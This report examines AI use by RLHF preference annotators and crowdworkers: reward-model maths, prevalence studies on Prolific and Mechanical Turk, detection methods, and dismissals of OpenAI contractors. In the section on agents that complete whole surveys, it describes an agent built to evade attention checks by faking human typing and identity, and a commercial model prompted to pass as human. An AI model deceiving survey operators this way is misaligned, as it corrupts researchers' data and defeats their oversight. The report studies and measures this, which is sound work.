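# AI use among preference annotators and crowdworkers, and its effect on their labels

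## What do preference annotators do, and what counts as AI use?

Preference annotators, also called raters, are paid to read two AI-written responses to the same prompt and record which one is better. Each recorded choice is a preference label. AI companies use these labels to train chatbots and other assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some annotators are specialists whom a labeling company has recruited because they have a science degree, a programming job or a second language. Others are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk.

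Preference annotators are paid to put human judgment into the training data, but it has become harder to be sure that their labels reflect it. An annotator can show both responses to a chatbot and copy its verdict. Many annotators also talk to chatbots at home, and may come to prefer the kind of responses they are used to. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), researchers at EPFL, Prolific and Microsoft Research gave crowdworkers a summarizing task with no rule about AI, and estimated that around 30% of them used a language model.

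Companies now generate many preference labels with AI, but they still use human labels in training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the balance between the two in the latest models as unknown. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". At OpenAI, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026).

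### From a prompt to a trained assistant

Companies publish little about how they collect labels, though NVIDIA is a partial exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 40,000 of the company's comparisons were collected, and a single label illustrates how the rest were made.

The task begins with a prompt that a real person once typed to a chatbot. Two models from a pool of 17 each write a response. The annotator reads both and picks one of six verdicts, from "much better" for the first response to "much better" for the second. She can't choose a tie, but she can declare both responses invalid. She also writes a justification of 10 to 50 words. A lab training its own assistant would rather take both responses from recent versions of that assistant, because models differ in how they write, as Lambert explains, and labels on a closely related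 model's output are more useful for training.

Annotators have less freedom than the word "preference" suggests. NVIDIA's guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and an annotator who finds two responses equal should slightly prefer the shorter one. Personal taste presumably matters most in close calls that the instructions don't settle. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow such instructions at all or go by their own values.

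For NVIDIA, three to five annotators rate each pair of responses separately. NVIDIA keeps the three ratings that agree most, discards the pair if those three span more than two points, and otherwise averages them. OpenAI's contractors read the user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses.

Next comes the reward model. This is a language model that engineers have altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for a response to a prompt. Its training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability:

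P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, and exp is the exponential function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so about 73 of 100 annotators should choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

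To train the reward model, engineers adjust it until its scores make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each label carries a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B, and the larger penalty moves the scores further. Training often ignores how strongly she preferred one response. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work collected preferences on an eight-point scale but still reduced them to a binary choice.

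In the last step, the assistant responds to a set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an optimization algorithm trains the assistant to give high-scoring kinds of response more often. A habit that annotators favored in a few thousand pairs can therefore appear in conversations that no annotator reads.

### What the formula takes for granted

Two assumptions in this procedure matter once annotators use AI. The first is that annotators judge independently, so one annotator's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the usual version, in which each label is a random draw from the whole population's preference between the two responses, and remarks that the field has relied on it "unconsciously". The paper's own model allows for tired or lazy annotators, who judge some pairs carefully and label the others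 at random.

Labels copied from one chatbot can distort a reward model more than random labels do. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, a score difference of 0.41, and 30% of annotators answer at random. A then wins 57% of the labels and the difference shrinks to 0.28, so the reward model still favors A, but by less. If the same 30% instead copy a chatbot that always picks A, A wins 72% of the labels and the difference rises to 0.94, more than twice the true figure. If the chatbot always picked B, A would win only 42% of the labels, and the reward model would score B higher even though most people prefer A.

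Hiring more annotators corrects for random labels but not for labels copied from a chatbot. Checking for agreement may even make the copying problem worse. A rule like NVIDIA's, which keeps the three closest verdicts out of as many as five, will tend to favor annotators who consulted the same chatbot over those who thought for themselves, because the first group agrees. The problem remains when annotators use different chatbots, since language models that act as judges share many of their errors. *JABER* (2026) cites work suggesting that a set of such judgments may contain considerably less independent evidence than its size implies.

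Some disagreement is also worth keeping. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most disagreements in human-labeled datasets to causes such as vague prompts and differences over style. If copying removes those disagreements, the data look cleaner but hold less information.

The other assumption is that annotators' preferences stay fixed and, in particular, do not depend on the models being trained. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing methods treat preferences as static although AI systems can influence them. On one reading they offer, the reward model captures people's judgments at the time of labeling, and the assistant is then trained against those judgments. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same objection about moral judgments, which researchers often collect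 in a single session. If preferences change while a company is still collecting labels, the standard formula has no term for the change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) points out that real changes in preference then look like label noise.

Chatbots could create a feedback loop. Last year's labels shaped the assistant that annotators use this year, and if using it changes what they like, this year's labels partly record the assistant's own style. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites research on a similar loop in recommender systems, where a system's recommendations contaminated the data for its later training, increasing uniformity and reducing the benefit to users. Whether the same happens to annotators has to be tested. Lambert says that human preferences drift, but he lists how repetitive labeling shifts them as another open question.

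### On-task use and exposure

Copying a chatbot's verdict is different from growing fond of its style, so this report uses separate terms for them. On-task AI use means consulting or copying a language model while doing the labeling task. AI exposure is a person's accumulated experience of AI output outside the item being labeled. It covers how much output they have seen, how recently, and from which models.

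Some companies let annotators use AI on the task, and others forbid it. NVIDIA encouraged its annotators to search the web but prohibited language-model tools. Some of OpenAI's contractors work under a stricter ban. Reviewers who check other contractors' work may not use even Grammarly or AI translation, according to an internal document quoted in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Skywork AI let its annotators consult models such as GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, provided that they did not rely on them fully and made the final judgment themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) still calls this "human annotation", so two datasets described that way can have been produced under quite different rules on AI use.

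A chatbot's suggestion can sway an annotator's label whether or not the annotator was allowed to ask for it. Permission only determines whether the annotator broke a rule. A ban on AI at work also does not stop annotators from being exposed to AI outside work.

Annotators can use AI to produce their labels or be exposed to it outside work, and a measure of one can miss the other. For example, an annotator whose contract forbids AI might follow the rule when comparing chatbot responses but talk to a chatbot for an hour or two in the evenings. A full recording of her work screen would show no violation, even though her exposure to AI is high. Another annotator might not use chatbots at home but, late in a shift, paste the difficult programming pairs into one and enter whatever it recommends. A questionnaire about her daily habits would class her as a light user, even though her labels on those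 pairs came from the chatbot.

Even the second Ruth has some exposure to model-written text, because she reads it for hours at work and brings her experience of earlier pairs to each new one. Every working annotator has some exposure, so a company can only choose among people who differ in how much they have had and whose models produced the text.

### Three ways a label can change

An annotator can let a model's recommendation replace her own judgment, as when Ruth enters one without weighing it. She can also make the judgment herself but be swayed by the model's suggestion. Or past exposure to AI may have changed her taste, so that even her honest, unaided choice differs from the one she would otherwise have made.

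Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, make similar distinctions for online experiments. They separate full delegation, in which an AI agent completes the study, from partial mediation, in which a participant uses a model for parts of it such as translation or wording. A third category, spillover, covers people who behave differently because of language models without using one at the time. One variety, residual spillover, comes from earlier exposure in unrelated settings and is the closest thing in their scheme to a taste shift, though their examples concern how people talk and generate ideas and have little to do with which of two responses a person likes. They argue that different forms need different countermeasures, and that a measure against one can make another worse.

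When a model's judgment has replaced the annotator's, the remedy is also to find the copied labels and throw them out. They don't reflect the annotator's opinion, and a company that wanted the chatbot's could have bought it directly. Liu and colleagues at Skywork estimate that a label from a language model often costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as full human annotation.

Deleting labels swayed by a model is a poor remedy, because they still partly reflect the annotator's own judgment, and the model's contribution may be a sound fact-check. A company can instead change the order of the work. Skywork had language models mark responses as correct or incorrect in batches before annotators reached them, mainly on objective questions. This saved much time, but it also meant that the model's verdict existed before the annotator's. A company could ask for the annotator's choice first, then show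 the model's, and keep both.

Neither measure addresses a taste shift, because the annotator has copied nothing and followed no suggestion. A search for copied work could also wrongly flag a heavy AI user's honest justification, since the reviewers in Cox's report look for repetitive words and AI-style punctuation, and Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that people's own speech has changed since ChatGPT appeared. Dropping her labels would discard a sincere preference, and perhaps a representative one if the assistant's future users use AI as much as she does. Before a company can decide whose taste the assistant should follow, it has to find out how much exposure to AI its annotators have had and whether those with more of it choose differently.

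## How common is language-model use among crowdworkers?

Most crowdworkers who use ChatGPT every week have used it during a paid task at least once, but they do so on very few of their tasks. The best current estimate for Prolific is about 1% of submissions. Researchers who studied a single task have found much higher rates: around a third of workers on a summary-writing task, and more than four in five in one small survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk. None of these figures measures on-task AI use specifically among people who compare two chatbot responses.

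### The summarizing experiments of 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for 33% to 46% of their summaries. The researchers chose a task that is tedious for people but easy for a chatbot, paying workers one dollar to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. The estimate is based on 46 summaries that 44 workers submitted around 1 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release.

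Nobody watched the workers, so the researchers inferred model use from the text. They trained a classifier mainly on 128 summaries that people wrote for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and 320 that ChatGPT generated. It classified at least 97% of test summaries correctly. Of the 46 new summaries, it rated 21 (46%) as more likely synthetic than not, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be synthetic. The keystroke records are consistent with these results because workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. Because the sample was small, the confidence intervals for the two percentages together span 20% to 61%.

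The same researchers and three colleagues then repeated the task on Prolific. In the published version of *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimate that 33% to 35% of 161 workers used a model on 3 July 2023, when the instructions didn't mention AI. On 23 July they ran the task again with 720 workers, split at random into nine groups that combined requests not to use AI with obstacles to using it. The estimate was 27.6% in the group with neither, 24.0% with a direct request alone, and 21.5% with only the abstract shown as an image, so that workers couldn't copy it. It fell to 15.9% with both the request and the image, and to 15.8% with the request and copy-paste disabled. Just asking for a summary "in your own words" made almost no difference.

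Asking workers directly not to use ChatGPT seems to have changed how many admitted using it more than how many used it. Among workers who faced no obstacle, the request lowered the share who later said they had used ChatGPT from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of use changed by less than four percentage points. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 80 people. But the researchers also identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used ChatGPT, because they had finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of its web page, and only 11 of them admitted it. A company that bans AI and then asks its annotators whether they used it will probably learn little from their answers.

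Workers who often used ChatGPT in daily life were 18.7% more likely to use it for the task, so on-task use and exposure tend to occur in the same people. The summaries that the classifier flagged were much more alike than the human ones, but they kept more of the abstract's key terms (40.1% against 31.2%), which is one measure of quality. Paying workers by that measure would have rewarded those who used a chatbot. The paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, and later authors cite it under that date, but its data are from July 2023.

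### What survey takers report and what they paste

Answering surveys is closer to preference labeling than writing summaries is, since surveys mix written answers with choices and ratings. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants reported using a language model to help them answer open-ended questions. The figure counts people who had ever done so, not the share of answers written with a model's help. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that the team surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, of whom about a quarter said they sometimes used AI for this and fewer than 10% said they did so very frequently. Users most often wanted help expressing their thoughts, and many used AI when they found the instructions unclear.

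In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of AI use while people took a survey. In July and August 2025 they recruited 250 people in the United States, all with approval rates above 98%, to answer questions about drones and privacy. The survey page recorded keystrokes, copying, pasting and switches between tabs. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words of outside text. They also flagged anyone who pasted something for every open-ended question, which would catch people who send a chatbot screenshots. Finally, they flagged anyone whose pasted text contained traces of a chatbot's interface, such as the words "Ask ChatGPT", and anyone who admitted to using AI at the end of the survey.

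| Version of the survey | Platform | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| 5 minutes, copy-paste disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27.5%, judged by hand |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences within Prolific could easily be, since 8% of 50 is four people and 2% is one. Four out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. The 83.7% for Mechanical Turk may not be a rate for independent workers. About 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so a few operators may have been running many of the accounts.

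Nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI, not even the five people the copy-paste rules had flagged. On Mechanical Turk, 19 of the 49 people who took the ordinary version admitted to it, and the rules had already flagged 17 of them.

Flagged participants passed a multiple-choice comprehension check only 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else. All three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly, so they suggest that flagged participants gave the written questions to a chatbot but clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice ones. Such carelessness would matter a good deal for preference labels, which are mostly clicks. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so the gap may be due more to the platform than to AI use.

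Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk didn't produce good answers. In the group with pasting disabled, 29.4% of people wrote useless or irrelevant replies, such as "traffic jam" in response to a question about data policy. The keystroke record was missing for 13.7% of the group, which suggests that they had turned off the page's scripts and could still paste. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave copy and paste on. Blocking it also removes one of the best signs of AI use. The researchers who ran the Prolific experiments had already noted this drawback.

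Xu and Malkin didn't know which participants had really used a model, and they wrote their rules after reading the same responses that they went on to classify. The rules would wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor and miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer. One survey question does provide some independent support for the rules. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153.

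Estimates are higher when studies use looser criteria for language-model use. Rilla and colleagues describe a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. They refer to this as "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", but they offer it as an illustration, and the figure is better read as an upper limit than as a rate. In their main study, they blocked pasting and added checks for bots, and only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

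### Matching chat histories to paid tasks

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the guesswork by using the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, along with Prolific's records of the studies they took part in. Those records cover 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

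The researchers first found that in 1.76% of submissions, the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting and finishing the study. They then used a language model to check whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer in those exchanges. The model flagged 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total, with a confidence interval from 0.72% to 1.32%. The lead author labeled 100 of the submissions that overlapped with ChatGPT use by hand and agreed with the model on 88. Whatever errors the model made, the ChatGPT use visible in those histories can't exceed 1.76% of submissions.

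Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. But workers averaged more than 1,700 submissions each, and only 13.5% of them had used it on at least 2% of their submissions. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of assisted submissions, an average of more than 200 each. Even within an assisted submission, workers usually asked ChatGPT about particular questions and answered the rest themselves.

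Questionnaires seem to miss much of this use. In July 2026 Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The rest took part in a list experiment, in which they reported only how many statements on a list were true of them. The researchers then compared average counts for lists with and without a statement about AI use. This method protects anonymity, but its estimate was 14.2%, which was not significantly higher. About 63% of the surveyed workers use ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used it on a study, the total would be at least 43%. The donors' long records may explain part of the gap, since one use in 1,700 submissions is enough to count a donor as a user. Forgetting and concealment probably explain some of the rest.

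The 1% figure leaves out chatbots other than ChatGPT, and 76.5% of the donors used at least one of those more than once a month. If they used the others on paid tasks as much as they used ChatGPT, the true rate would be about 2%. Choosing weekly ChatGPT users makes the figure too high, since more than a third of workers use ChatGPT less often than that. People who donate their chat histories may also be unusually honest, though these donors did so months before anyone asked for their Prolific records. These problems don't seem large enough to explain the gap between 1% and 30%. The likelier explanation, which Sehgal and colleagues also give, is that AI use can be common on a task such as summarizing and still be rare across more than 127,000 studies of all kinds.

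Workers had little financial reason to avoid using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for the others. For 60 of the assisted submissions with a payment decision, the study's instructions had explicitly prohibited AI, and all 60 workers were paid.

The harm done by a given rate of AI use depends on what the researchers want to measure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) analyzed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. Sehgal and colleagues report that, in that study's simulation, a 10% rate of AI assistance would shrink an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. At 1%, the loss would presumably be too small to notice.

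### Agents that complete whole surveys

AI agents, which are language models that can operate a browser, can take a whole survey alone rather than just help a person answer it. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent to test whether the usual checks would stop it. He gave it an invented identity, including an age, an income and a home state, and a memory of its earlier answers. It typed one key at a time, made and corrected typos, and paused for about as long as someone with its assigned education level would take to read. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

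Westwood showed that such fraud is feasible, but wrote that the field had no precise measure of its scale. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey is much easier than keeping an account active on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behavior over many studies. They also argue that participants in the debate confuse AI agents with people who ask a chatbot for help.

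The largest count so far supports them. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Their checks flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as agents, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. Even on Mechanical Turk, most of the flagged responses may not have come from language models. Gordon says in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that these responses showed poor comprehension and consistency, whereas chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all measures when his team gave them the survey. Crude scripts, which were filling in online surveys long before ChatGPT, would better explain the poor responses.

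Prolific has a stake in this result. The company paid for the study, employs Gordon and built the detector. Westwood pointed out to Retraction Watch that outsiders can't test the detector. It correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by agents and all 124 completed by people. But four of the five agents were ordinary commercial products, and Prolific had made the fifth. An agent that someone else had designed to avoid detection would be a harder test.

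Some commercial agents refuse such work. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told each of three agents to fill in versions of the drone survey 90 times. Gemini's agent refused every time, Claude's finished 35 surveys and Perplexity's finished 28. On the version that asked for human answers only, Claude's agent refused all 30 times and Perplexity's finished seven. When the agents finished a survey, they nearly always disclosed that an AI had answered. This is only mildly reassuring, because Westwood got a commercial model to pass itself off as human with a prompt of about 500 words.

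### Is use increasing?

Writers on this subject often use the word "increasingly", as in the first sentences of the abstracts by Xu and Malkin and by Rilla and colleagues. Language-model use among crowdworkers is plainly higher than it was before ChatGPT, but it is much less clear whether it has kept rising since 2023, because hardly anyone has measured the same thing twice.

The published estimates don't establish whether use has risen or fallen over time. On Mechanical Turk, they go from 33–46% in 2023 to 83.7% in 2025, but the earlier range comes from a text classifier on a summarizing task and the later figure from copy-paste rules on a survey. On Prolific, the share of people who say they have ever used AI on a study drops from 34% in the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero to between 11% and 14% in 2026. It seems unlikely that real use fell by more than half, since the questions and samples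 differed.

Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to detect AI-generated written answers in four surveys from 2021 and three that ran between July 2023 and June 2024. The model flagged 6% of the 2021 answers, presumably all false alarms, and 31% of the later ones. The rate was higher after the release of ChatGPT but did not rise steadily from then on. It was 49% in July 2023, 18% in March 2024 and 25% in June 2024. The March survey ran on Prolific and the other two on Mechanical Turk, so these rates come from different groups of workers.

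The size of the jump also depends on the detector. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the answers from 2021, which makes it useless as a detector. Zhang, Katoh and Pei also generated chatbot answers to the survey questions and looked for close matches among the real ones. At their strictest setting, and with the plainest prompt, 0.2% of the earlier answers matched and 2.1% of the later ones. With this method, the highest rate was in June 2024, not July 2023. The estimated share of AI-generated text among the later answers is therefore 2% or 31%, depending on the method, and whether that share rose or fell over time also differs between methods.

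The chat histories collected by Sehgal and colleagues are the only long series from one platform with one method, and they show no trend over more than three years. Language-model use could still have increased. Workers may have moved some questions from ChatGPT to other chatbots, which the histories don't cover. The result also applies only to people who already use ChatGPT weekly. If more crowdworkers have become weekly users since 2022, the overall rate on Prolific has gone up even though the typical user's habits have not changed. Such growth seems likely, but none of these studies measured it.

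### From writing to choosing between two responses

Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported language-model use near one third for text-heavy crowd work. That figure is a poor guide to use among preference annotators, who mainly read and click. A chatbot saves a crowdworker most of the work of writing a summary, but it may save an annotator very little, because she has to paste in a prompt and two responses to get a verdict she could have entered with one click. If she doesn't care about accuracy, clicking at random is faster. But comparing two long answers about tax law or a programming bug is hard work, and a chatbot will do it in seconds.

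Detection also works differently for preference labels. Researchers who studied writing examined the text or checked for pasting, but a click leaves no such evidence. NVIDIA requires a written justification, which gives a reviewer something to examine. But an annotator might choose a response herself and have a chatbot write up her reasons, much like the survey takers who wanted help expressing their thoughts. An AI-written justification therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot made the choice.

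Chat histories don't have this limitation, and they show that people ask chatbots what to choose. In the data of Sehgal and colleagues, 52.6% of assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-form answer, and 55.1% involved a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* predicted that AI use would spread to multiple-choice questions. It has, although assisted submissions involving fixed-form answers made up only about 0.5% of all submissions.

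The rate for preference labeling could well be higher. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance on studies that took longer and paid better, and among workers who used ChatGPT more. Because a few workers account for most of the use, the average rate is also a poor guide to any one dataset. If 20 annotators label 500 pairs each and one of them asks a chatbot about every pair, 5% of the labels record that chatbot's judgment. Without such a heavy user, AI may affect almost none of the labels.

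More direct evidence may come from *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), a registered experiment due to end in December 2026. The researchers plan to give about 3,000 Prolific participants a set of tasks that includes both summarizing and data labeling, while varying the pay, the obstacles to AI use and the penalties for it. This would allow a comparison of AI use in writing and labeling within the same group of people. But it would describe only crowdworkers in a single short study, not the contractors who rate responses for AI companies, some of whom have lost their jobs for using AI.

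## Do the people who rate answers for AI companies use AI on the job?

Some raters do use AI on the job, and their employers have dismissed people for it. The evidence comes from anonymous workers and from contractors whom reviewers caught, so it shows that this happens but not how often. Most of the evidence is about written work rather than choosing between two responses.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

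In September 2026 Cox reported for the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. He spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which puts the number of contractors on such projects at more than ten thousand. Two of the contractors he spoke to said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One said they saw colleagues use it "all the time" and that reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using it, saying they "just needed a little boost", and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

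"Tons" could still be a small share of contractors. If employers dismissed 100 out of 10,000 contractors a year, that would be only 1% of them, but about two dismissals a week. Someone who reads the projects' chat channels might remember that as constant. A count of dismissals would also miss everyone who used AI undetected, and it might include a few people who never used it. The testimony is compatible with AI use by a few percent of contractors or by most of them.

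Matthew Sparkes had published similar accounts in *New Scientist* three months earlier. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026) quotes him calling the practice "seemingly widespread" on the word of multiple whistleblowers. The forum user Infrapink reposted what two of the workers, under the pseudonyms Alice and Bob, told Sparkes. Alice has ChatGPT complete her training tasks and tells it to avoid em dashes and other familiar signs of AI writing. She says that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught. Bob secretly used AI on tasks for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same.

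People who agree to talk to a reporter about cheating are not a random sample, and if Alice is right, neither are the people who lose their jobs for it. But the two reporters' sources worked for different companies, so one badly run project probably doesn't explain all of their accounts.

### What employers forbid and how they check

Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Mercor told him that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. NVIDIA had a similar ban for its comparisons, while Skywork AI let annotators consult chatbots. Bob says that management at Outlier "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning", so annotators there may have labeled two batches of the same kind of data under different rules. On Prolific,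 researchers can ban AI use in the instructions for a single study, but they don't always enforce these bans, and they paid for the 60 submissions that broke one.

On the OpenAI projects, some contractors review the work of others. Under their instructions, they may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable. The caution seems justified, since GPT-4 did badly as a detector on survey answers from before ChatGPT. Reviewers look instead for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly, and are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue".

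Reviewers can't easily find out whether their suspicions are correct. In the workers' Slack channels, many people post an example and ask "Is this AI?", and one contractor told Cox that "usually the answer is yes". But the colleagues who answer didn't see the example being written, and they are judging something that somebody already found suspicious. Reviewers who learn from such answers may become more confident without getting better at recognizing AI use.

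The instructions also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because contractors who know the signs can hide them. This is a sensible way to catch people, but it leaves an innocent contractor with nothing specific to dispute. Alice's account suggests that contractors already know at least some of the signs.

Outlier tracked workers with Hubstaff, which took screenshots of their desktops at random intervals, and Bob searched the images for chatbots. A screenshot can expose a worker who asks a chatbot which of two responses to click, even if she writes nothing for a reviewer to read. But the chatbot has to be open on that computer at that moment, so she could avoid detection by using her phone. Participants in consultations for GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report on data work and content moderation, described a more intrusive check, in which employers verify workers' activity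 through live video.

Companies may not know who is rating their answers. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in worker accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. Outlier hires worldwide and bases pay on what is customary in each country, so an account from a high-wage country is worth buying. If the buyer does the work, the company's record of the account holder's education, language or AI habits is about someone other than the rater.

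### Writing answers and rating them

Contractors also do a lot of work other than rating. Josh Dzieza describes some of it in *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature that also appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Katya, a writer who says she lost her work to ChatGPT, joined a Mercor project where several hundred people invented questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then wrote a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours. Dzieza reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding intelligent but weren't reliable enough.

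Writing tasks are probably overrepresented among the known cases of AI use, because a chatbot could save a contractor most of the hours a writing task takes, and reviewers can inspect the text. Of the signs of AI use that reviewers look for, only speed applies to someone who just clicks to rate answers.

*AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) gives the clearest account of AI use in rating itself. It describes a Kenyan annotator who decided to stop following the rules after a platform suspended his account. He ran several accounts in different countries and used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes. While Dzieza was interviewing him, ChatGPT was rating another chatbot's responses for him on seven criteria. He is only one annotator, and he had already given up on the rules, but he said his work got high marks for quality. If so, a chatbot could do the whole rating job in 2023 without reviewers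 objecting.

Annotators on Project Lily, OpenAI's program for reviewing real ChatGPT conversations, would have particular reason not to use ChatGPT to make their judgments. According to the documents Cox obtained, contractors there train the model to flatter and agree with users less, and not to present itself as human. The guide also asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". An annotator who asked ChatGPT whether one of its replies was too flattering would get an opinion from the model whose flattery she was supposed to correct. She might also send a stranger's private conversation to an outside account. OpenAI filters personal information out of the prompts before contractors see them, but acknowledges that some gets through.

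Reviewers on Project Lily can at least examine the summaries and critiques that contractors write, but they could still miss a contractor who takes the rating from a chatbot and writes the critique herself.

### What workers stand to gain and lose

Workers paid per task gain the most from using a chatbot. If a $10 task takes an hour by hand and ten minutes with a chatbot, a worker who uses one can earn $60 an hour instead of $10, provided there are enough tasks. A contractor paid by the hour doesn't earn more by finishing early, but she can still save effort or meet a deadline she would otherwise miss.

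Those deadlines can be tight. Sawyer, who rates the output of Google's AI products, had to complete dozens of tasks a day within 10 minutes each, according to a *Guardian* report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the labor union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Crowdworkers often turn to AI when they find instructions unclear, so some of these workers probably do too.

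The survey's sponsors campaign for better working conditions, and 160 people is a small sample of a large workforce. But contractors with different jobs describe similar pressure. Participants in GIZ's consultations complained of low tolerance for mistakes, which gives workers a reason to check their answers with a chatbot even when they have time to do the task themselves.

Mercor's threat to remove people should deter them less when they expect the work to end soon, because they have less to lose and more reason to finish as many tasks as they can before it does. Mercor paused Katya's project without warning two days after she started, and canceled it a few days later. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Dzieza also quotes a worker on Slack who wanted to know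 how long the tasks would last, and therefore "whether I can sleep or not".

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of workers also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. By contrast, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists such as lawyers, programmers and investment bankers.

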